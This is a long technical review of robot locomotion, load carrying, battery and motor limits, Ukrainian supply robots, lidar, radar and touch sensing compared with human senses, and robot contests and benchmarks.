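Overall, the adjustable policy succeeded in 85% of its 80 trials and the fixed policy in 67.5% of its 80. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real. It seems to come from the slopes, since neither policy was clearly better on the higher step.

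An 85% success rate is still poor for deliveries, because a robot crossing ten such obstacles would arrive with all its boxes only about 20% of the time. Strapping the boxes down would help a great deal. Namura and colleagues suggest loose carrying only as a complement to strapping, for instance on building sites where tying down each item would take too long.

In their simulations, the adjustable policy also succeeded less often as the load grew. Over a wide range of terrain, some of it harder than anything in training, it succeeded 80% of the time with no boxes, 76% with one, 69% with two and 55% with three. The third box reduced the success rate more than the first two together.

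None of these loads comes near LS3's 181 kilograms, partly because researchers often use small robots. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, trained a policy for the much heavier Unitree B1. The robot reached 3.5 metres a second and climbed stairs without cameras, but only in simulation.

### Using the arms while walking

A load in a robot's hands is harder to manage than one on its back, because it moves relative to the body and the arms push on the body whenever they move it. Suppose a robot of mass m pulls sideways on something with a force F at height h. To avoid tipping, it has to shift the point where its weight presses on the ground by

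x = Fh / (mg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a 74-kilogram humanoid that pulls with 30 newtons (about the weight of three kilograms) at a height of one metre, x is about four centimetres. That is easy with both feet planted well apart. In the middle of a step, the robot stands on one foot perhaps ten centimetres wide, so it has only about five centimetres on either side.

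Walking also disturbs the hands. If the body sways by two centimetres with each step, the hand does too unless the arm corrects for it, and a key has to meet its lock within a few millimetres. Training an arm policy on a fixed stand and a walking policy without arm movements leaves out both the sway and the forces from the moving arm.

Fu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks*, split control of a 74-kilogram humanoid, Tiangong 2.0 Pro, between a learned policy and a conventional program. The policy moved the 12 leg joints, while the program moved the arms towards a box that the head camera had located. The policy also received the positions of the arm joints so it could respond to the arms' movements. During training, the simulator moved the arms at random, gently at first and more strongly once the robot could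 walk steadily.

The real robot carried five-kilogram boxes through a replica of a factory, squatted to put them on a rack, and also took boxes off a pallet. Fu and colleagues call its walking consistently stable but don't report how many attempts it made or how often it fell. The floor was flat, and the robot used grippers made for boxes in place of its hands. This is good evidence that a humanoid can carry a box across a factory, but little evidence that it could carry one over rubble.

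*Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026) proposes moving boxes that are too heavy to lift by pivoting them along the ground, as people do with a wardrobe. The ground bears much of the weight, but the method would hardly work on loose stones.

### Long hikes without cargo

Robots have gone much further when they carried only their own equipment. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026) sent a four-legged ANYmal D robot down a 10.1-kilometre trail near Zermatt in Switzerland. It descended 1,220 metres over gravel, rocks and grass, with slopes of up to about 30%. It walked autonomously 96.7% of the time.

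A person first clicked rough waypoints on a satellite map, and software joined them up along known hiking paths. Every ten seconds, the robot sent camera images to a general vision-language model. The model named what it saw and gave each thing a risk between 0 and 1, such as 0.1 for a path, 0.5 for grass and 1 for a lake. A faster network then estimated how likely each pixel was to belong to each label. The risk of a pixel is

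risk = Σ vᵢpᵢ

where vᵢ is the risk of label i and pᵢ its probability. A pixel that is 70% likely to be path and 30% likely to be grass gets a risk of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. The robot projected these values onto a map of the surrounding eight by eight metres. One learned policy used the map to choose a direction, and another moved the legs.

The hike needed two major interventions, both at construction zones. In the first, the vision-language model recognised a fence but the faster network failed to mark it in the image, and the robot walked into it. In the second, the planned route led towards dangerous ground that the network couldn't distinguish from the path. On a second hike of 2.4 kilometres around a lake, the robot was autonomous 97.5% of the time, but an operator had to stop it at the water's edge and help it past a turnstile.

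The robot used gpt-4-vision-preview on the hikes, which OpenAI released in 2023. A current model could probably interpret the robot's surroundings much better, but a better model alone would not have prevented the collision with the fence. Miki and colleagues also made each hike only once, in daylight and mostly good visibility.

They point out that even a novice can steer the same robot through difficult terrain, which suggests that choosing a route limits it more than moving its legs. That seems right for trails, but the legs are still a problem on loose scree. *Botany Meets Robotics in Alpine Scree Monitoring* (2025) reports that an older ANYmal reached its survey sites on trips of 1.2 and 1.8 kilometres, but gaps between the rocks could trap its feet or make it stumble. A person steered it there, at no more than 0.8 metres a second. Narrow footholds are less of an obstacle than they used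 to be. In *MARG* (2025), a Go2 crossed beams nine centimetres wide.

### Batteries and hot motors

Engineers measure how much energy a machine needs to move with its cost of transport, the energy it uses divided by its weight and the distance it covers. The distance a robot can travel on one battery is therefore

range = battery energy / (cost of transport × mass × g)

A robot that weighs 70 kilograms including its load and has a one-kilowatt-hour battery can walk about 10 kilometres, assuming a cost of transport of 0.5. It uses 0.5 × 70 × 9.81, or about 343 joules, per metre, and the battery holds 3.6 million joules. Another 20 kilograms of cargo would cut the range to about eight kilometres if the cost of transport stayed the same.

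Hills cut it further, because lifting 70 kilograms back up the 1,220 metres of the Zermatt trail takes about 0.23 kilowatt-hours, nearly a quarter of this battery's capacity, before motor losses.

At one metre a second, the robot in the example would walk for almost three hours. Rivière and Denain put the limit for the best four-legged robots at two hours. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that Unitree advertises up to five hours for its B2. The same paper describes an ANYmal that surveyed a hectare of forest in 20 minutes. It suggests that the robot could cover three hectares per charge, which would take about an hour.

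LS3's petrol engine made the robot noisy but also gave it its endurance. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about 12 kilowatt-hours of heat. Even if an engine turns only a fifth of that into motion, it delivers roughly ten times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery.

Heat can stop an electric robot long before its battery runs out. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to the current I, but the heat in its windings is I²R, where R is their electrical resistance, so doubling the force quadruples the heat. A robot that holds a crouch while carrying a box heats its knee motors even when it isn't moving, which the range formula doesn't account for.

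Overheating seriously limits Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids. Understanding AI quotes Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that a year or two ago a G1 could carry a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most, then had to cool for 30 minutes to an hour. Unitree has improved the design, and operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest, or 20 to 36 minutes of work an hour. Humanoids can now outrun the fastest people over 100 metres, but a sprint is too short for much heat to build up. Overheating may be a worse problem for Unitree than for other makers because it uses cheaper parts.

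### Wheels, tracks and legs

Wheels avoid much of this heat because they can bear a load without effort from the motors. They also use less energy on firm ground. Rivière and Denain put the battery life of wheeled robots at 10 to 20 hours per charge, though these robots struggle on rough or sloping ground. Tracks spread the weight over a larger area, so they sink less in mud, but they lose more energy to friction and wear faster. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) explain in *Acrobotics* that legged robots can climb, crouch, step over gaps and use stairs, but are more likely to slip or trip.

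In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot with wheels at the ends of its legs completed the same outdoor course six times. Every run took more than an hour, and the motors never shut down from heat, partly because the researchers had taken measures to reduce it. The battery fell from 89% to 46% over a run. Two of the runs needed human help, once because of a misplaced traffic cone and once because of a parked truck, which the robot could not safely go around because it could not detect fast-moving cars well enough.

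Speed makes rough ground harder for wheeled machines too. DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, aimed to make off-road vehicles drive themselves about as fast as people drive them. In Texas in late 2023, its light vehicles drove with nobody on board at up to about 48 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a vehicle on loose ground needs roughly 30 metres to react and stop. From a sensor two metres above the ground, the line of sight to a ditch 30 metres away is only about four degrees below horizontal, so little of the ditch is visible. The walking robot at Zermatt could manage with a map that reached four metres in each direction.

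*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports 67 serious losses of balance at speed, of which 23 happened after the robot left the trail and 20 when its wheels slipped on dry gravel. Going faster also made the robot's map worse. The robot leaned back to stay stable, which tilted its sensor upwards, so it measured less of the ground ahead.

### Supply robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has probably used load-carrying robots on rough ground more than anyone else. It began experimenting with wheeled and tracked supply robots after late 2023, when aerial drones had made driving near the front extremely dangerous (Kirichenko, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, 2026). The robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). The vast majority were simple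 supply runs.

These robots carry far more than the legged ones in recent experiments. The manufacturer says the four-wheeled Varkhan can carry 300 kilograms for 37 kilometres, or travel 50 kilometres empty, at up to 20 kilometres an hour (Mint, *Unmanned frontline*, 2026). One brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

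Almost all of these robots are teleoperated. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that because the robots are remotely controlled, they do not drastically reduce the number of people the army needs, although an operator survives when a robot is destroyed. Nobody publishes the exact share of missions that are teleoperated. But Ukraine's robots had made more than 100,000 front-line trips by August 20, 2026, and when an autonomous supply run was reported in October 2026, the regiment that carried it out called it the first of its kind in combat. If that is right, practically all the earlier supply runs had a human driver.

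Remote driving also makes the robots slow. Routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that enemy drones watch, and a broken video link can leave a robot stranded in a crater. TechRider.ro's *Internetul Starlink al SpaceX nu face față roboților de luptă ai Ucrainei* reports that slow satellite connections kept robots to about 10 kilometres an hour in 2025. At ten images a second, a robot at that speed travels 28 centimetres between images. In March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away and bring him back, an average of about two kilometres an hour.

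The mission counts are weak evidence of reliability. The army's system logs successful missions, which earn units points they can exchange for equipment, so the totals probably leave out most failures. War on the Rocks reports that mines, drones, gunfire, lost connections and difficult terrain frequently destroy robots. In one rescue, the army lost six robots before the seventh brought a trapped soldier back.

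In the autonomous run, the robot drove itself for 93% of a 20-kilometre route and a person drove it the other 1.4 kilometres, according to *93% of route without operator*. The regiment wants one dispatcher to handle several robots, and if each robot needed a driver for only 7% of the way, one person could in theory handle up to 14. However, another robot had already driven the route and scanned it with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and new shell craters would make such a model out of date.

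## Measurements of machine sensing against human senses

Machines are clearly better than people at measuring distance and speed and at sensing in the dark, but worse at detecting fine detail, at touch and at understanding what they detect. The comparison also depends on range, wavelength, dust, the area covered and how quickly each can sense. In the driverless supply run in Ukraine, for example, the vehicle relied on a laser scan that recorded the route far more exactly than any driver could remember it, but a driver could have recognised a new shell crater at a glance.

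### Distance and detail

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* gives the usual wavelengths as 905 and 1,550 nanometres. The distance to the object is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t the delay. An echo from 100 metres away takes about 0.67 microseconds, and measuring the distance to within three centimetres means timing it to about 0.2 nanoseconds. The lidar repeats this in many directions and so builds up a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of separate points.

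Lidar measures long distances more accurately than human eyes can. The Velodyne Puck, a widely used lidar, is typically accurate to three centimetres at up to 100 metres, according to *ShotcreteDepth* (2026). At 100 metres, a person's two eyes view an object from directions that differ by only about a thirtieth of a degree, so people judge such distances largely from cues like familiar size.

Human eyes resolve much finer detail than lidar. 20/20 vision, the optician's standard, means resolving one arcminute, which is 2.9 centimetres at 100 metres, and many people see finer detail than that. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, slid a screen towards and away from 18 observers and found an average limit of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, which corresponds to pixels 1.9 centimetres wide at 100 metres. Hesai's AT128 lidar, according to its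 data sheet, spaces its points 0.1 degrees apart horizontally, or about 17 centimetres at the same distance.

The table also shows how many points or distinguishable details would fall on a person 100 metres away, treated as a rectangle 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall. It includes a finer lidar from Hesai and a thermal camera with the specifications given in *Thermo-LIO* (2026).

| Eye or sensor | Spacing at 100 m (across × down) | Points on a person |
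|---|---|---|
| Eye, 20/20 standard | 2.9 × 2.9 cm | about 1,000 |
| Eye, average of 18 observers | 1.9 × 1.9 cm | about 2,500 |
| AT128 lidar | 17 × 35 cm | about 14 |
| AT512 lidar | 9 × 9 cm | about 110 |
| Thermal camera, 640 × 512 pixels | 24 × 25 cm | about 14 |

Fourteen lidar points can show that something the size of a person is standing there, but they can hardly show whether that person is facing the machine or holding up a hand to stop it. However, the lidar measures the distance to each point precisely, even in the dark.

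The comparison overstates the eye's advantage in two ways. Ashraf and colleagues used high-contrast patterns, and a grey boulder on grey gravel has much less contrast. People also see this sharply only at the centre of their gaze. Ten degrees to the side, the limit was 2.3 times lower, and at 20 degrees the median was 22 pixels per degree, still about twice as fine as the AT128's ten points per degree.

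Lidar makers are narrowing the gap with human vision. In April, Hesai (2026) announced the ETX, which can detect a wooden block of 15 by 25 centimetres at 150 metres. At that distance, a person with 20/20 vision could distinguish about three details across the block's height and six across its width. The same month, RoboSense (2026) presented a lidar chip that produces 2,160 by 1,900 points and has a range of 600 metres. These are the manufacturers' figures, and both products are due to enter mass production in 2026.

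A lidar's range depends on how much light the target reflects. Ouster's *Introducing the REV8 OS Family* lists a maximum range of 500 metres for the OS1 Max lidar, but 200 metres for a surface that reflects 10% of the light, such as dark clothing. In clear daylight, a person can see a truck several kilometres away, which is beyond the lidar's maximum range.

### Senses that people lack

Radar works like lidar but with radio waves. Modern vehicle radars mostly use frequencies around 77 gigahertz, which correspond to a wavelength of about four millimetres. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo by

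Δf = 2vf/c

where v is its speed and f the radar's frequency. At 77 gigahertz, a speed of one metre a second shifts the echo by about 510 hertz. The radar therefore measures the speed of each point directly, while most lidars and cameras have to compare successive images.

Radar's long wavelength makes its picture coarse. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a ten-centimetre antenna, that is about 2.2 degrees, or nearly four metres at a distance of 100 metres. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) reports that in a smoke-free tunnel, the lidar points clearly traced the walls, while the points from several radars had no discernible shape. Those radars also gave readings only when the vehicle and its surroundings were moving relative to each other, which would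 be a serious weakness if somebody were standing still in front of a parked machine.

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off as infrared radiation, so they need no light. The one in the table takes 50 images a second and can distinguish temperatures less than 0.035 °C apart. A person stands out sharply against cold ground at night, but much less against gravel that the sun has heated to skin temperature.

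An event camera has no fixed frame rate. Each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness I has changed enough since its last signal, when the brightness was I₀:

|log I − log I₀| ≥ C

C is a fixed threshold. Because the rule depends on the ratio of the two brightnesses, it works in both deep shadow and bright sun. A pixel can respond within microseconds, but a still scene in steady light produces almost no signals unless the camera moves. *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, a review of sensing in surface mines, notes that mines have so far made little use of event cameras, although glaring pit walls next to dark shadows overwhelm ordinary cameras.

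Satellite positioning gives a machine its place on the map, for which people have no sense at all. The receiver times the signals from several satellites. For satellite i at position sᵢ, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where x is the receiver's position and b the error of its clock. A clock error of one microsecond adds 300 metres, so the receiver has to solve for b along with its three coordinates, which takes at least four satellites. Ordinary receivers are accurate to a few metres. Adding corrections from a fixed station nearby, a method called RTK, reduces the error to a few centimetres. Under the open sky of a building site this generally works well, but the walls of a deep pit block some signals and reflect others.

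### Dust, smoke, fog and rain

Fine dust and fog droplets are close in size to the wavelengths of visible and infrared light, so they scatter it strongly. According to *FogDrive* (2026), fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 micrometres, far less than radar's four-millimetre wavelength, and hardly affect radar. Raindrops are much larger, so heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does.

In daylight, fog should be worse for a lidar than for the eye. The share of light that gets through is

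T = exp(−βd)

where d is the distance and β grows with the density of the fog. Light from an object crosses the fog once on its way to an eye, but a lidar pulse has to go there and back. If 10% of the light gets through in one direction, only 1% of the pulse survives the return trip. Some of the pulse also bounces back off the droplets and creates false points.

Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, tested AT128 lidars on a large dump truck in dust. One laser pulse can return several echoes. When they kept the strongest echo, the nearby dust cloud dominated the data. Keeping the farthest echo preserved more of the ground and the objects behind the dust. They also found that dust returned weak echoes while traffic cones and a mannequin returned strong ones, so their software can discard weak points that lie above the ground. But it could also discard a real object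 whose echo the dust has weakened.

The mining review describes a field trial of a lidar and a 77-gigahertz radar side by side on working haul trucks. The radar's range and number of readings stayed stable through dusty shifts. In controlled experiments, dust began to cause errors in lidar distance measurements once less than about 71 to 74% of the light got through. But dust can cause false radar detections that software has to filter out.

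A lidar can fail completely in smoke. *AF-RLIO* (2025) describes a small wheeled robot that drove through an outdoor area filled with artificial smoke. A program that estimated the robot's position from lidar and motion sensors alone had an error of 12.8 metres. Three programs that used radar had errors of 0.55 to 0.67 metres. The most accurate of the three also used lidar, since radar is less precise in clear air.

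Combining lidar and radar requires a way to tell when the lidar has become unreliable. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) proposes watching for signs such as missing points and sudden changes in point density.

Sprayed concrete, which builders use to line tunnels, can be even worse. While collecting the ShotcreteDepth recordings in a sealed workspace, researchers tried a second, solid-state lidar, but it could not measure any distances through the particles in the air.

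Lidar can still help in bad weather. In *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to one system that used cameras and radar raised its detection score in adverse weather from 41.5 to 66.4 out of 100. Adding a camera to systems with lidar and radar sometimes lowered the score, because rain or snow on the lens acted as noise. Driverless mine trucks carry several kinds of sensor because bad weather affects some more than others.

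Sensors can also fail in clear air, in situations that give people little trouble. Lidar has difficulty detecting glass because the beam passes through it. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a mirror can reflect a beam away completely and leave a hole in the map. Wood and glass can be nearly invisible to radar, according to *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025).

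High-visibility vests are a more worrying case, because people wear them so that drivers will notice them from far away. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports that a lidar reliably detected their reflective strips only up to about 3.6 metres. Beyond that, a strip five centimetres wide could fall between two neighbouring beams. A lidar with more closely spaced beams would detect the strips reliably from farther away.

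### Coverage and reaction time

A lidar such as the OS1 Max covers a full circle, while a driver has to turn to look behind. But a lidar with a wide view can still have a large blind spot. The AT128 lidar covers 120 degrees horizontally and 25.4 degrees vertically. If it is mounted three metres up with its view centred on the horizon, it cannot detect the ground within about 13 metres, or any part of a person 1.7 metres tall within about six metres.

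Machines therefore need short-range sensors too. RoboSense's Peacock chip has a field of view of 180 by 135 degrees and detects objects as close as five centimetres. Ultrasonic sensors, which time the echoes of high-pitched sound, reach only about five metres, but dust hardly affects them.

Machine sensing also depends on knowing exactly where each sensor points. Otsuki and colleagues explain that large dump trucks often travel to a site in pieces, so crews remove or shift the sensors and have to realign them on uneven ground. An alignment error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by 87 centimetres.

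Computers react faster than people to simple events. A lidar that scans ten times a second may take up to 0.1 seconds to scan a given object, and the mining review cites software that processes each scan in about 0.05 seconds, for a total of up to about 0.15 seconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and often a second or more to brake for something unexpected. At 30 kilometres an hour, a truck travels 1.3 metres in 0.15 seconds and 8.3 metres in a second.

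Dust reduces this lead. One way to tell dust from a solid object is to check whether whatever was detected is still there in the next few scans, and waiting for three more scans adds 0.3 seconds. An excavator's hydraulics add a further delay, but they slow a human operator just as much. A general AI model that takes several seconds to interpret an image is slower than a person.

### Touch

The human hand has four main kinds of touch receptor. Two respond mainly to steady pressure and stretching of the skin. The others respond to changes, such as a glass starting to slip or a drill buzzing, and can follow vibrations of several hundred cycles a second.

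In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) gave a robot gripper two cheap touch pads. Each pad is a grid of 32 by 16 points whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. The table compares the gripper with a human hand.

| | Human hand | Gripper with two touch pads |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 1,000 receptors per fingertip | 512 points per finger |
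| Speed | Vibrations up to several hundred cycles a second | 99 readings a second, enough for vibrations up to about 50 cycles |
| Coverage | The whole hand, with some 17,000 receptors in its hairless skin | The inner faces of two fingers |
| Kinds of sensation | Pressure, stretch, slip, vibration, temperature and pain | Pressure |
| Durability | The outer skin renews itself within weeks | Pads need replacing, and a new pad's baseline readings differ from the old one's |

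The number of touch-sensing points on a robot finger is no longer far below that on a human finger. Speed, coverage and durability are bigger problems, and a control policy trained with one sensor pad may respond wrongly to signals from its replacement.

The GelSight sensor uses a camera behind a soft gel to film how the gel deforms, which gives fine detail but only at the speed of an ordinary camera. Evetac uses an event camera instead, so it responds much faster. *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that used both sensors for tasks such as turning a key and assembling gears. The policy gave little attention to Evetac while the robot was reaching for an object, and much more at the moment of contact.

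Yang and colleagues also measured how much touch helps. For each of three tasks, they trained four versions of the same policy on the same 200 or so demonstrations. The versions had the touch pads, a wrist camera, both or neither, and all had two other cameras. Each figure in this table comes from 60 trials.

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
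| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera in all three tasks, although the difference for the plug could be due to chance. This makes sense for the bag, since no camera can show whether the fingers have closed on the marker. Much of the gain on the whiteboard came from picking up the eraser, which the robot did 48 times with touch and 23 times without. Success on the whiteboard was fairly easy, since the robot only had to erase half of the marked area. Touch made no difference when the robot just had to put a rigid block in a box.

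These results support a milder version of Brooks's argument about touch. Robots can do some delicate work with cameras alone, but they do it more reliably with touch, especially where the hand or the object blocks the cameras' view of the contact. Yang and colleagues used one robot and a small model with no pretraining on robot data, so a larger model might make better use of its cameras.

Touch has also improved pretrained models, but the gain depends on how developers supply the readings. In *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 averaged 28.2% success across five tasks with cameras alone. Adding the touch readings directly helped little overall and lowered success at screwing in a light bulb from 28% to 16%. Average success rose to 62.8% when the researchers gave the model the difference between expected and actual touch readings. In *SimpleTouch* (2026), a new way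 of using touch readings averaged 77.5% success on six tasks, compared with 45.2% for the best comparable touch-based policy.

*Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) partly addresses Brooks's complaint that nobody has a tradition of recording touch. It describes a policy, trained partly on touch recordings from people, that succeeded 70% of the time on average across five tasks. A version that had touch input but did not have to predict its next touch readings succeeded 42% of the time, and a version with only vision succeeded 26% of the time.

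Touch can also make up for what light-based sensors miss. In *TransDex* (2026), a robot hand with touch sensing waited for contact with a glass cup before turning it. Without touch sensing, the hand started turning before its fingers had reached the cup and often risked knocking it over.

All these studies chose tasks in which contact matters, so the average gain across a day's ordinary work would probably be smaller.

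### Detecting and understanding

Detecting an object means establishing that it is there and where it is, while understanding it means knowing what it is and what it implies for the job. Otsuki and colleagues give the example of a truck, which can drive through a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. The standard lidar network they started from had categories only for cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, and none for excavators, traffic cones or rocks. On rough terrain, the program that separates ground from obstacles also mistook bumps for obstacles or small rocks for ground, depending on its settings.

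A model can usually tell which of two scenes is more dangerous and still misjudge whether a scene is safe. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) showed two small vision-language models 355 pairs of pictures. Each pair had the same worker and excavator, with the worker close to the machine in one picture and well away from it in the other. The models recognised both the worker and the excavator, and they judged the nearer worker to be in more danger in 79% of pairs for the first model and 73% for the second. But the first model also called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and the second called all of them hazardous.

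Zhou describes the model's hazard score as

S = b + Δr + ε

where r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if not, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and ε is random variation. The constant b covers everything else, including the mere presence of a worker and an excavator in the same picture. The model reports a hazard if S is above zero. If b is 2 and Δ is 1, the safe scene scores 2 and the dangerous one 3, so the model ranks them correctly and raises the alarm for both. When Zhou removed the worker from the pictures, one model's alarm rate dropped to 11%.

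Zhou then based the first model's decision on the model's own internal estimate of where the worker stood. This raised the share of safe scenes it judged safe from 36% to 58% without making it miss more hazards. It would still be intolerable as a safety system, because a camera that checked a safe scene once a minute would raise about 25 false alarms an hour.

These were small models, and the best models today are much better at questions about pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to about 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of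 wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text.

The 73% depends on the mix of questions, so it doesn't predict what share of a robot's mistakes would be visual. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

Question selection affects the scores even more in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that models found too easy. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the remaining questions in at least one of three attempts. On counting, no model exceeded 27.5%. The gap between 65.6% and 98% is due more to how the researchers chose their questions than to the models.

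*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks and attributed 53% to perception. The most common single faults were missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people averaged 70%, while the best model averaged 51.5%. On one of the 13 tasks, people scored 93% and no model scored more than about 7%.

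A question-answering test can show that a model has a particular weakness, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. That is a good reason for concern if a robot uses the same model to count the workers around it, but the test doesn't measure the robot's error rate on a building site. The robot may have lidar, several cameras and the chance to move for a better view, which make counting easier. It also has to work with mud on its lenses, respond within a fraction of a second, and do so without anyone asking it the right question at the right moment. Many machines use a dedicated person detector instead, which the test doesn't cover.

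Measuring that error rate requires a trial on the machine itself, with mannequins standing, crouching and half hidden behind spoil heaps, in clear air and in dust. The trial would also have to run for many hours with nobody in danger, to count false alarms.

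## Contests, benchmarks and trend lines

In June 2015, 23 teams brought robots to Pomona, California, for the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA had set up the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident to improve robots for disaster work. Each robot had an hour to do eight tasks on battery power, with a badly degraded link to its operators, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). The tasks were driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall with a power tool, a surprise task, crossing rubble or uneven blocks, and climbing stairs. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, said a person could do all eight in five minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

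The winning robot, DRC-HUBO from the Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency's challenge*. It could kneel and roll on wheels in its knees. Its team leader told IEEE Spectrum, in *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge*, that walking on two legs was not yet stable enough. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who belonged to one of the teams and collected reports from many of the others, write in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that most of the humanoids did fall, and that no two-legged robot that fell got back up.

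Every robot was controlled partly by people and partly by software. Typically a person marked the valve in a camera image, and software then worked out its exact position and size, planned the movement and kept the robot balanced. Operators could also correct individual footsteps. They caused many of the failures, and each of the top six teams made an operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task.

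The software was also fragile. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Atkeson and colleagues judged that only two of the teams that tried every task, one of them their own, had robots that could have survived both days without people rescuing them.

Without a rerun of the whole course, a comparison with 2026 has to go task by task.

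| Task in 2015 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Drive a vehicle | Routine for cars with built-in computers in some cities, but not for a humanoid at the wheel |
| Get out of the vehicle | Not routine; a self-driving vehicle needs no robot in the seat |
| Open a door | Robots have done it in tests, including with a self-closing pull door |
| Turn a valve | Robots have made similar movements in tests, such as turning a key |
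| Cut a hole in a wall | Epoch AI's February review credited no autonomous robot with using a drill |
| Surprise task | One model averages 59% on simple new tasks after a single demonstration |
| Cross rubble or rough ground | Four-legged robots walk long trails with little help, but loose rock can still trap their feet |
| Climb stairs | Routine for four-legged robots without heavy loads |

Driving is the clearest success. Understanding AI reports that Waymo has robotaxis in 11 cities. Tasks that need hands have moved from remote control to autonomous tests, but not to routine use.

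### Races between humanoids

Beijing has held a half marathon for humanoid robots every April since 2025 and the World Humanoid Robot Games every August. The robots' times have fallen rapidly.

| Race | 2025 winner | 2026 winner | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | Over 20 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34 s | 2 min 22 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

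The 2025 sprint time comes from SBS, the other track results from the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026), and the half-marathon times from China Daily (2026). The sprint record fell three times during the 2026 Games, to 9.39, 8.86 and then 8.64 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

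Only four of 21 robots finished the first humanoid half marathon within the four-hour limit, according to Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reports that the rules allowed battery changes and backup robots, subject to a time penalty, and that the winner changed batteries three times.

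More than 100 teams took part in the 2026 Beijing half marathon for robots, and about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). A remote-controlled robot from the phone maker Honor finished first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but another Honor robot, which steered itself, won because the scoring favoured autonomy. It was only about 4% slower, even though it hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint. China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* reports that staff had to make adjustments before it could finish.

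The sprinters in August were highly specialised. Scott Walter of the investment fund RoboStrategy explains in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that their designers had removed the hands, the wrists and several other joints to save weight, and that the robots could not stop without crashing or run a bend. He presumably means the versions built for the sprint, since the same model won the 400 and 1,500 metres. Several sprinters hit a padded barrier after the finish, some gave off sparks, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers.

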